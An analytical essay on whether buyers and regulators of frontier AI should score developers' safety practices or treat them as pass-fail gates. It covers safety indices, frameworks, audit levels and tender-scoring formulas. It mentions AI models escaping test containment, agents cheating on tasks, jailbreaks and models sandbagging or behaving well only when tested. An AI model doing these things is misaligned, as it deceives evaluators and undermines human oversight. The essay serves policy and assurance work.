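# Safety criteria in licensing and procurement of frontier AI: scoring versus pass-fail thresholds

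## Licences, contracts and two ways to count safety

Safety criteria determine how an AI developer's handling of severe risks affects a regulator's decision to allow a product on the market or a buyer's choice between products. Suppose a government department wants an AI system to find and repair flaws in the software its networks run on, and two companies bid. The first has the more capable model, but its containment is weak: models it was testing have gained access to outside computers they were not meant to reach. The second isolates its test systems and can show how, but its model finds fewer flaws. If the department scores capability, price and safety and totals the points, the first bid may well win, because a large lead in capability can outweigh a poor containment score. If the department makes adequate containment a condition of bidding, it excludes the first company before comparing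 the models.

Both answers are reasonable. The department has networks to defend, and the better model defends them better. But the containment failures happened on the developer's side, and most of the people they put at risk had no say in the purchase. Officials have begun to worry about this kind of failure. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed on 3 December to announce how they will monitor their models so that none gets into computer systems in unexpected ways.

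### The terms

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They also conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute. California's legislators have since set numerical thresholds. Their law covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance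 Frameworks* (2026).

*Safety practices* are what such a company does to find and limit severe risks: testing, safeguards, security, internal governance and incident reporting. Many developers describe some of these practices in a *safety framework*, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a test shows danger.

On a *scored criterion*, an applicant or bidder earns points, which the assessor adds to their points for other criteria such as price. A *pass-fail threshold*, or gate, is a minimum condition, and the assessor rejects anyone who fails it, whatever their other merits. Adding up points is the most familiar kind of *compensatory rule*, which is any decision rule that lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Published ratings of AI companies work similarly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI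 came first for risk assessment but second overall, behind Anthropic, because the overall grade also covers areas such as governance and transparency.

A *licence* is official permission that the law requires for an activity, such as releasing a model. Registration, by contrast, only requires a company to make itself known to the authorities. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that large developers must register in New York by 1 January 2027. Registering does not involve asking the state for permission to release anything. *Procurement* is how an organisation, public or private, chooses suppliers and agrees terms with them.

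Licensing and procurement can each use either scoring or pass-fail thresholds, even though a licence decision ends in a yes or a no and a tender ends in a ranking. A licensing authority could add up marks for testing, security and governance and license every company above a certain total, which would let good testing make up for bad security. A buyer can reject a bid that lacks a required audit without scoring it.

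### Developer, model, deployment and use

In the example, the department counted a company's laboratory practices against its bid to supply software. Whether that is fair depends on which of four things the department is judging: the developer as an organisation, the model, the model as deployed with its safeguards, or the buyer's own use of the model.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the clearest case for looking at the developer. It points out that some serious risks do not come from a model's features. A company may guard a powerful algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign state steals it and builds dangerous models of its own. It may vet new staff carelessly and let a saboteur into the team that runs its critical systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. Testing a finished model would reveal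 none of these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but would almost certainly have fallen below the computing threshold in a California bill of that year. They would prefer the law to cover companies that spend above some level, such as $1 billion a year, on frontier research.

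However, a judgement about a developer provides little information about any one of its products. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and gave none better than a C+, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the method did not suit its approach to development, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

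Tests of the model itself measure what it can do and how it tends to behave. One such test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results, gives AI agents ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat to complete them. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, a November 2026 model, cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs.

Developers release models to the public with safeguards: training to refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who may have an account. Gray Swan measures these safeguards separately by trying jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round them. A single attempt to extract help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The same underlying model can also be released with different safeguards. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes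 Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to the public, as essentially the company's more restricted Mythos model with extra guardrails. An assessor who passed Fable 5 would have learned little about the risk of releasing Mythos. Safeguards on open models are even less dependable, because users can download the model and modify it. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open models fared worst on Gray Swan's tests.

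Buyers control how they use a model. The same model may draft letters in one office and hold administrator rights over a network in another. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advises companies to restrict what AI systems may access and to keep a way to switch off autonomous functions. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector. That defence is limited because, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, users have little ability to detect dangerous properties that arose in training, let alone correct them.

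The department in the example could therefore do everything right on its own premises, find nothing wrong with the first company's product, and still be paying a developer whose test systems endanger other people. It can take the containment problem into account only by judging the developer.

### What a licensing authority can do and what a buyer can do

A licence can cover more than the release of a model. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the development of a frontier system into hardware assembly, training and deployment, and shows how each stage could require its own licence. The owner of a data centre would hold one licence, and the developer that trains models there would hold another. Smith would not wait until deployment, because thieves could steal a powerful model from a poorly secured data centre during training. An authority that examined only finished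 models would also miss containment failures before then. His alternative is a single deployment licence with conditions on how the company trained the model.

Refusing a release licence shuts a product out of a whole market. Something similar happened in the United States in June 2026, although the country had no licensing law. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq, and could do so only by disabling both models for all customers. The administration lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier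 models* reported that the order says nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* still called the result a licensing regime, and the worst version of one, because officials had acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

A buyer's refusal usually harms a supplier less than a refused licence, because the supplier can still sell to other customers. The size of the loss depends on the customer. Governments in low- and middle-income countries spend about 13 per cent of GDP on procurement, some $5.4 trillion a year, but products containing AI are still a small share of that, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. A very large buyer can also restrict a supplier's sales to others. When the US Department of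 Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, the label also barred defence contractors from using the company's technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn it.

That dispute also shows that a buyer can have several relations with one supplier at once. Mondaq reports that the Pentagon applied the label in response to Anthropic's attempts to limit how its customers may use its models, so the buyer penalised the developer over what the developer regarded as a safeguard. The same government depended on the company. NDTV cites media reports that it used Anthropic's technology in military operations in Venezuela and Iran. People close to the president also criticised Anthropic publicly. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, co-leader of a presidential council, as saying that Anthropic's chief executive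 had come to Washington to say he had built a cyber weapon.

Government and developers also want the same scarce staff. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent head, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

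A safety score from such a buyer may reflect grievances or needs unrelated to safety. Licensing has the same problem, because the regulator may belong to the same administration. Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company lay behind the June order. The stakes of a biased decision are higher in licensing, where a refusal closes the whole market to a product.

As of December 2026, the United States has no law requiring a licence to release a frontier model, although *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes proposals in Congress that would let the government block a release. Federal purchasing terms have begun to cover AI, but they deal mostly with government data, human oversight and notice of incidents (MeriTalk, *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*).

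### Safety as a differentiator and safety as a floor

Supporters of scoring see safety as something developers can compete on. Safety practices are new and uneven, and no company does everything well. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. With scores like these, a minimum near the median would require little change from most companies, and a minimum near the top would exclude nearly all of them. Scoring rewards each improvement, including those made by the leading company.

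Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appealed to a similar motive in July 2026 when he proposed a standards body to test frontier models before release, at first on a voluntary basis. He expected developers to want the test because it marks them out as important, and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes him describing "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". Smith, who favours licensing, warns that overbroad restrictions could limit competition by locking in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies.

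The argument for a pass-fail safety threshold is that a buyer who accepts weaker containment in return for more capability gets the capability, while strangers bear much of the risk. Ordinary commerce deals with harm to strangers through insurance, bonds and compensation funds. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, points out that these all assume somebody can pay afterwards. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so on this view permission has to come first, and neither price nor performance should substitute for it. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, would apply the idea across borders by having countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and independent audits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario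 Amodei, has argued for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, modelled on the aviation regulator.

The two positions can be combined. Hassabis's plan uses both in sequence, starting with a voluntary test that developers would have to pass to deploy a model in the US market once it had proved effective and robust. Supporters of either approach can accept a few minimum conditions with points for exceeding them. They still disagree about which practices assessors understand well enough to require, and which harms an advantage elsewhere could offset. Containment is a difficult case for supporters of scoring, because the department in the example would be accepting a risk on behalf of people it had not consulted.

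The case is also difficult for supporters of minimum conditions, because a minimum condition works only as well as the assessor can tell who meets it. Brundage (2026) wrote that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. If the department cannot tell a company that seals off its test systems from one that merely says it does, it will pass both.

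## What assessors can examine, and how far the results can be trusted

The department in the example needs to find out whether a bidder really seals off its test systems. It can take the company's word, read what the company has published, have outsiders test the model, or pay auditors to inspect the company on site. The later options cost more and require less trust in the company, but all four are better at exposing a failure than at ruling one out.

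### Statements, frameworks and system cards

A developer's statement in a bid or an interview shows what the company is prepared to claim, but gives outsiders no way to check it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

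A published safety framework gives an assessor more to examine, because the company commits itself in advance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these documents typically state when the company will run its tests, who will oversee the policy and how the company will revise it. An outsider can check the company's later conduct against such commitments if the wording is firm and stays in force. In February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside red teams (testers who play the attacker) try its safeguards. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by August it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several other places. Google DeepMind named three internal councils with oversight duties in one version of its framework and replaced them in the next with an "appropriate governance function". Because companies can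 rewrite their frameworks, a buyer who gives credit for one is crediting only a particular version.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) was an early attempt to grade these frameworks, made when only four companies had published one. It has seven criteria. Credibility and robustness concern effectiveness, meaning whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it would still do so if some assumptions proved wrong. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern adherence, including whether the staff who carry out the policy have the resources and independence to do so. Transparency and external scrutiny concern what outsiders can confirm. The criteria are divided into 21 indicators, such as safety margins and clear ownership, and graders give each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). They could grade by survey,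 by a survey followed by a workshop and a second round of grading, or in an audit with access to confidential information.

The rubric has no weights, and the paper recommends against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would deserve no praise even with an A on everything else. A footnote suggests multiplying weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a very low score on one drags down the total. Multiplication has that effect, but the weights don't affect the ranking, because they scale every company's product by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, the formula would have to raise it to a higher power.

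Six researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The paper scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be. A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. A bare acknowledgement earns 10 per cent, and a thorough treatment with minor gaps earns 75. Wording such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

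Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. Anthropic leads because it scored 49 per cent on governance, against OpenAI's 35. OpenAI is ahead on the average of the other three dimensions, by about 33 to 29, so a buyer who gave governance less weight would rank OpenAI first. The researchers chose a deliberately aspirational benchmark, built on decades of practice elsewhere, so a score of 34 per cent does not mean that Anthropic is a third of the way to being safe.

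The paper acknowledges that its scoring checks whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything, or commit to using auditors who lack the expertise, and still score well. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's framework came first, but in February 2026 the company replaced that version with one that omits its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally.

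A system card, the report a developer publishes about a particular model, contains results as well as intentions, including which dangerous capabilities the company tested for and what it found. SaferAI left system cards out of its scoring because they record what a company did once and vary in depth even among one company's models. The developer also decides what to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that system cards often omit details of method and sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, so a buyer can't question those evaluators.

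### Outside evaluations and audits

Outside evaluators can run tests that the developer did not choose. Before several releases, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary user can. Their work was voluntary, took place under confidential contracts, and depended on the companies' goodwill and sometimes on their money. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored contained a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference.

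Evaluators also look mostly at models, which would not help the department with its containment problem. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a true finding about one part of a company that misleads people about the whole. They describe four ways it happens:

- Auditors examine the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company.
- The company changes a filter or connects a new tool after the test, and the result no longer describes what customers use.
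- Components that are safe separately become unsafe in combination, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of a system that chains many actions together.
- The public interface is secure, but the servers that store the model are not.

Their remedy is to audit the whole company, with access to its unpublished information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

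| Level | Duration and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost and earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; feasible now |
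| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's inner workings; logs, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
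| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

The kind of evidence changes most between the first two levels. At AAL-1 the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on what they have seen themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, compare decision records with its policy, and check that the model in service is the one they examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits.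 They call their cost figures very uncertain. The two highest levels depend on technology that does not yet work well enough. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that already test AI models or other products, so the group has a stake in the demand for audits.

A buyer needs to know an audit's scope as well as its level. The Anthropic framework that SaferAI scored provided for roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to procedural compliance. A reviewer could therefore confirm that staff had filed every required report without assessing whether the risk was acceptable.

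### Safety cases and incident records

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Developers can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, that controls would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A bidder would probably use the second argument for containment. It would list every route from its test machines to the outside world, name the control that closes each one, and attach the results of attempts to get past those controls. An assessor can then challenge the argument one step at a time, which is hard to do with a system card.

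The company writes its own safety case, however, so without an audit the case is only the company's statement. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, AAL-2 auditors verify most or all of it. Auditors may also miss a danger that the company never thought of, and developers have promised little effort to find such dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave nine of the twelve frameworks zero for commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10 per cent. The median score was 6 per cent for measures against loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction. Most companies described lines of research in this area, so a safety case on loss of control would have little to cite.

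Incident records show what has gone wrong in practice, regardless of a developer's framework or test results. The first bidder's models did reach outside computers, and arguments about its controls don't change that. A clean record is much weaker evidence. A company that monitors its systems closely and publishes what it finds will have a longer list of incidents than one that does neither. Serious failures are also rare, so their absence proves little. If a developer has made ten releases without a serious incident, and each carried the same independent risk, the record is still compatible with a risk of about one in four per release at the 95 per cent confidence level.

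### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index draws on most of these kinds of evidence. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered material on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise against absolute standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the six domains, so existential safety, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

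Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, where an A is 4.0. It led in five domains, and its best grade was a B+ for information sharing. No company did better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. The table compares these results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and SaferAI's scores.

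| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | not rated |
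| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | not rated |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 (F) | not rated |

The index measures openness along with safety. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The five companies that answered its questionnaire took the top five places. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and it gives reviewers material that they lack for the other companies, though careful companies may also be more likely to answer. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A buyer might reasonably regard that endorsement as a political position rather than a safety practice.

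### How reliable the grades are

The institute keeps its seven experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far they agreed. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. That probably makes the scores more consistent, but outsiders still cannot tell how often graders working separately would have differed. The 2024 rubric's designers expected inconsistency, especially among the middle grades, and suggested publishing the spread of grades alongside the average.

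Small differences in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the two editions of the index, and its grade dropped from C+ to C because the boundary between them is 2.3. The institute had also added two indicators and a new panel member between editions, so the drop may not reflect anything OpenAI did. If a minimum grade were required, a developer could therefore fall below it without having changed its practices.

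The two instruments produce fairly similar rankings at the top and bottom. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. For the five companies that both rated, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.7 with the December index and 0.9 with the July edition, though five companies are too few to prove much. The ratings are also not independent, because the institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks. Even so, the reviewers placed Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI had Meta one point ahead. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes such differences to scope, since it counts only written commitments while other ratings include research and system cards. That explanation is fair, and it means that a buyer's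 choice of index partly determines the result.

Some grades in the July index are odd. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek received an F, although none of the three has published a framework. The institute says the ratings of these Chinese companies largely reflect the rules they operate under.

It is unknown whether a good document predicts good conduct. SaferAI's researchers leave testing the correlation for later work, and the examples they and the Future of Life Institute give are discouraging. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card after committing to share its test results. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but the institute reports that the company has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Unusually strong promises also warrant caution. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best score went to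 a company outside the five leading developers, possibly because companies with less capable models face less pressure to carry out what they write.

### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of tests is that a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Such a model might hide a dangerous capability by performing below its ability, known as sandbagging, or behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

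Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary runs, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of runs. Running the test ten thousand times would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be too low by a factor of ten, because larger samples don't correct for a difference between how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour if a model misbehaves more in what it treats as a harmless exercise. Gray Swan's cheating tests are therefore sound evidence that Gemini 4 Neon sometimes cheats, but weaker evidence of how often it cheats when customers use it.

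Better access helps auditors. At AAL-2, they examine a model's inner workings for signs of sandbagging and can test it with its safeguards removed. AAL-1 auditors, who mostly see inputs and outputs, can miss capabilities that only sophisticated prompting brings out. Brundage and colleagues also propose holding audits in secure environments where the developer cannot watch the tests, so that it cannot train its models to pass them. This does not prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested, so logs and incidents from ordinary use are a valuable check.

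### What could support a refusal

To refuse a licence or exclude a bidder, an assessor needs a finding that a second assessor would reach independently and that the company can contest on the facts. Some practices already allow such findings, because anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, issued a system card by the day of release, named a person or committee with power to stop a launch, or given outside evaluators the access it promised. These checks don't measure quality, but two honest assessors will seldom disagree about the results.

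Adverse findings are also reliable enough to support a refusal. If outside testers get a model to give working help with a chemical weapon and others can reproduce the result, the safeguard has failed, even if the model knew it was being tested. An AAL-2 audit can establish that a company skipped its own release procedure, lacked a basic security control, or deployed a different model from the one it tested. A confirmed incident can also support a refusal if the assessor knows its cause and whether the company has fixed it.

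Assessors can grade other practices only roughly for now. They cannot yet say with much confidence whether a company's tolerance for risk is sensible, whether its measures against loss of control would work, or whether its staff feel free to object. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all twelve companies scores below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they accept, so assessors often have no stated standard to test them against. These grades can distinguish Anthropic from Mistral, but can barely distinguish Google DeepMind from Meta.

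Auditors can only partly verify containment. If they find an open route from a bidder's test machines to the internet, the department can exclude that bidder with confidence. Finding no such route shows only that the machines they sampled were isolated during the audit.

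## How scoring works

A buyer scores each bid on every criterion, multiplies each score by that criterion's weight and adds up the results. The total is S = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the bid's score on criterion i, wᵢ is the criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The bid with the highest total wins. Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, describe this weighted sum as widely used worldwide. They think it is popular because managers and suppliers can follow it as easily as purchasing staff can.

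Suppose three developers bid for the department's contract to find and repair software flaws. Each score is out of 100, and a higher price score means a cheaper bid. The weights are given as percentages for capability, price and safety, in that order.

| Bidder | Capability | Price | Safety | Total with weights 60/20/20 | Total with weights 50/20/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 50 | **79** | 74.5 |
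| B | 80 | 70 | 80 | 78 | **78** |
| C | 70 | 90 | 65 | 73 | 72.5 |

With the first set of weights, A's total is 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 79, and A wins by one point. If the department moves ten percentage points of weight from capability to safety, B wins by 3.5 points. B overtakes A once this shift raises the weight on safety from 20 per cent to about 22 per cent.

The ratio of two criteria's weights determines how many points on one make up for a point on the other. One extra point of capability makes up for three points of safety at 60/20/20, but only 1.67 at 50/20/30. A's 15-point lead in capability is therefore worth 45 safety points under the first set of weights and 25 under the second, while B leads by 30 on safety and has the cheaper bid. Officials who choose 60/20/20 may only mean that capability matters most, but they are also agreeing to let safety fall from 80 to 77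 in return for one more point of capability. They should check that they would accept that trade.

### Turning price into points

The buyer needs a formula to convert each bidder's price into a score. The most common one in the Dutch tenders that Schotanus and colleagues studied divides the lowest price by the bidder's price. In an example from the law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *Evaluating price in tenders*, quotes of £10,000, £15,000 and £30,000 score 100, 67 and 33 per cent of the available points. A linear version deducts points in proportion to how far a bid exceeds the lowest. It would give the £15,000 quote 50 per cent and the £30,000 quote a negative score.

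Alternatively, the buyer can fix the price scale in advance, for example with full marks at £5 million and none at £15 million. On that scale, the price scores in the table correspond to bids of £9 million from A, £8 million from B and £6 million from C. Each point for price is worth £100,000, and so is each point for safety if the two criteria have equal weight.

Some methods need no price score. The UK Government's *Bid Evaluation guidance note* (2021) and the Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Sourcing Toolkit Section 3* (2026) both include price per quality point, in which the buyer divides each bid's price by its quality score. American highway agencies convert quality into money. They multiply the days a contractor needs by the daily cost of delay to road users and add the result to the contractor's price.

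The choice of scoring formula can decide who wins a contract. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) applied 27 formulas to 382 real tenders without changing the bids or the weights. Some pairs of formulas gave the same winner in only 62 per cent of the tenders.

Stilger and colleagues also found that the lowest-price formula prices quality unevenly. In their example, a buyer of office copiers gives price a weight of 70 per cent and divides the rest equally among three quality criteria. A bid of €180,000 that meets none of the three ties with a bid of €210,000 that meets one, €252,000 that meets two and €315,000 that meets all three. The buyer in effect pays €30,000 for the first improvement, €42,000 for the second and €63,000 for the third. Safety calls for the reverse, since the worst failings are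 usually the ones most worth paying to correct. They prefer formulas that put the same price on every unit of quality.

### Scores that depend on the other bids

Scores on a fixed scale are *absolute*, meaning that each bidder's score depends only on its own bid. The lowest-price formula produces *relative* scores, because a new lowest bid changes every other bidder's score. Relative scores allow *rank reversal*, in which a bid with no chance of winning changes which of the other bids wins.

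This could happen with safety in the invented example. Suppose the department keeps the 60/20/20 weights but gives the safest bidder 100 for safety and marks the others in proportion. B's safety score rises from 80 to 100 and A's from 50 to 62.5, so B wins by 82 to 81.5. Then a fourth developer enters, with a safety score of 100, a weak model and a high price. It comes last, but because B is no longer the safest bidder, the safety scores of A and B return to 50 and 80, and A, the least safe bidder, wins by 79 to 78.

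Monckton Chambers' *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015) gives a similar example with prices, in which a new low bid reverses the order of two better bids that have not changed. Schotanus and colleagues tested how often this could happen in 211 Dutch tenders that used relative price scores. They found that adding a hypothetical losing bid could have changed the winner in 19 per cent of the tenders without a minimum quality score and 8 per cent of those with one. Many of these hypothetical bids were extreme, on average 42 per cent below the cheapest real offer. When the researchers instead removed the cheapest bid, the winner changed in about one tender in forty.

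Stilger and colleagues consider the danger of a reversal very low in practice, since buyers seldom remove a bid after announcing the ranking. But one Dutch municipality dropped its winning supplier when the product turned out to lack a promised feature. When it ran the formula again on the two remaining bids, the supplier that had come third beat the one that had come second. The second-placed supplier sued, and the court upheld the method but found that the municipality should have explained beforehand what it would do if it excluded a winner. A supplier can also cause a reversal deliberately by having a friendly company submit a bid designed to lose.

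Countries disagree about whether to allow relative scores. Portugal prohibits them in public procurement, while South Africa requires them for price whenever a contract has several criteria. The UK Government's *Assessing Competitive Tenders* warns that they can harm value for money. They are especially unsuitable for safety, because the least bad of several careless developers would get full marks. With an absolute scale, a developer can also work out how many points an improvement would add before deciding whether to make it. The economic argument for scoring depends on developers doing this.

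### The economics of scoring auctions

Economists call a tender with a published scoring rule a *scoring auction*. Suppose the rule gives each bid the score φ(q) − p, where p is the price and φ(q) is the amount of money the rule allows for quality q. A supplier that needs a score of t to win must charge φ(q) − t. If quality q costs it c(q) to provide, its profit is φ(q) − c(q) − t. The supplier can't control t, so it chooses the quality at which φ(q) − c(q) is largest. It keeps improving its offer until the next improvement would cost more than it adds to φ(q). If a safety point is worth £100,000, a developer will make the improvements that cost less than £100,000 a point and no others.

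A weighted sum with a fixed, linear price scale fits this model. The results below may not hold for buyers who use the popular lowest-price formula, because it doesn't fit the model.

Che (1993) showed in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* that a buyer does better by paying somewhat less for quality than it is worth to the buyer. A supplier that can produce quality cheaply keeps part of its cost advantage as profit, and that profit grows with the quality the buyer asks for. By paying less for quality, the buyer gives up some quality but saves more on price. This works only if the buyer can commit to the rule, because once the bids are in it will be tempted to choose the offer it really prefers. Applied to safety, the result would mean giving safety less weight than buyers think it deserves. That makes sense for a buyer trying to save its own money, but it ignores others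 who would have benefited from the extra safety.

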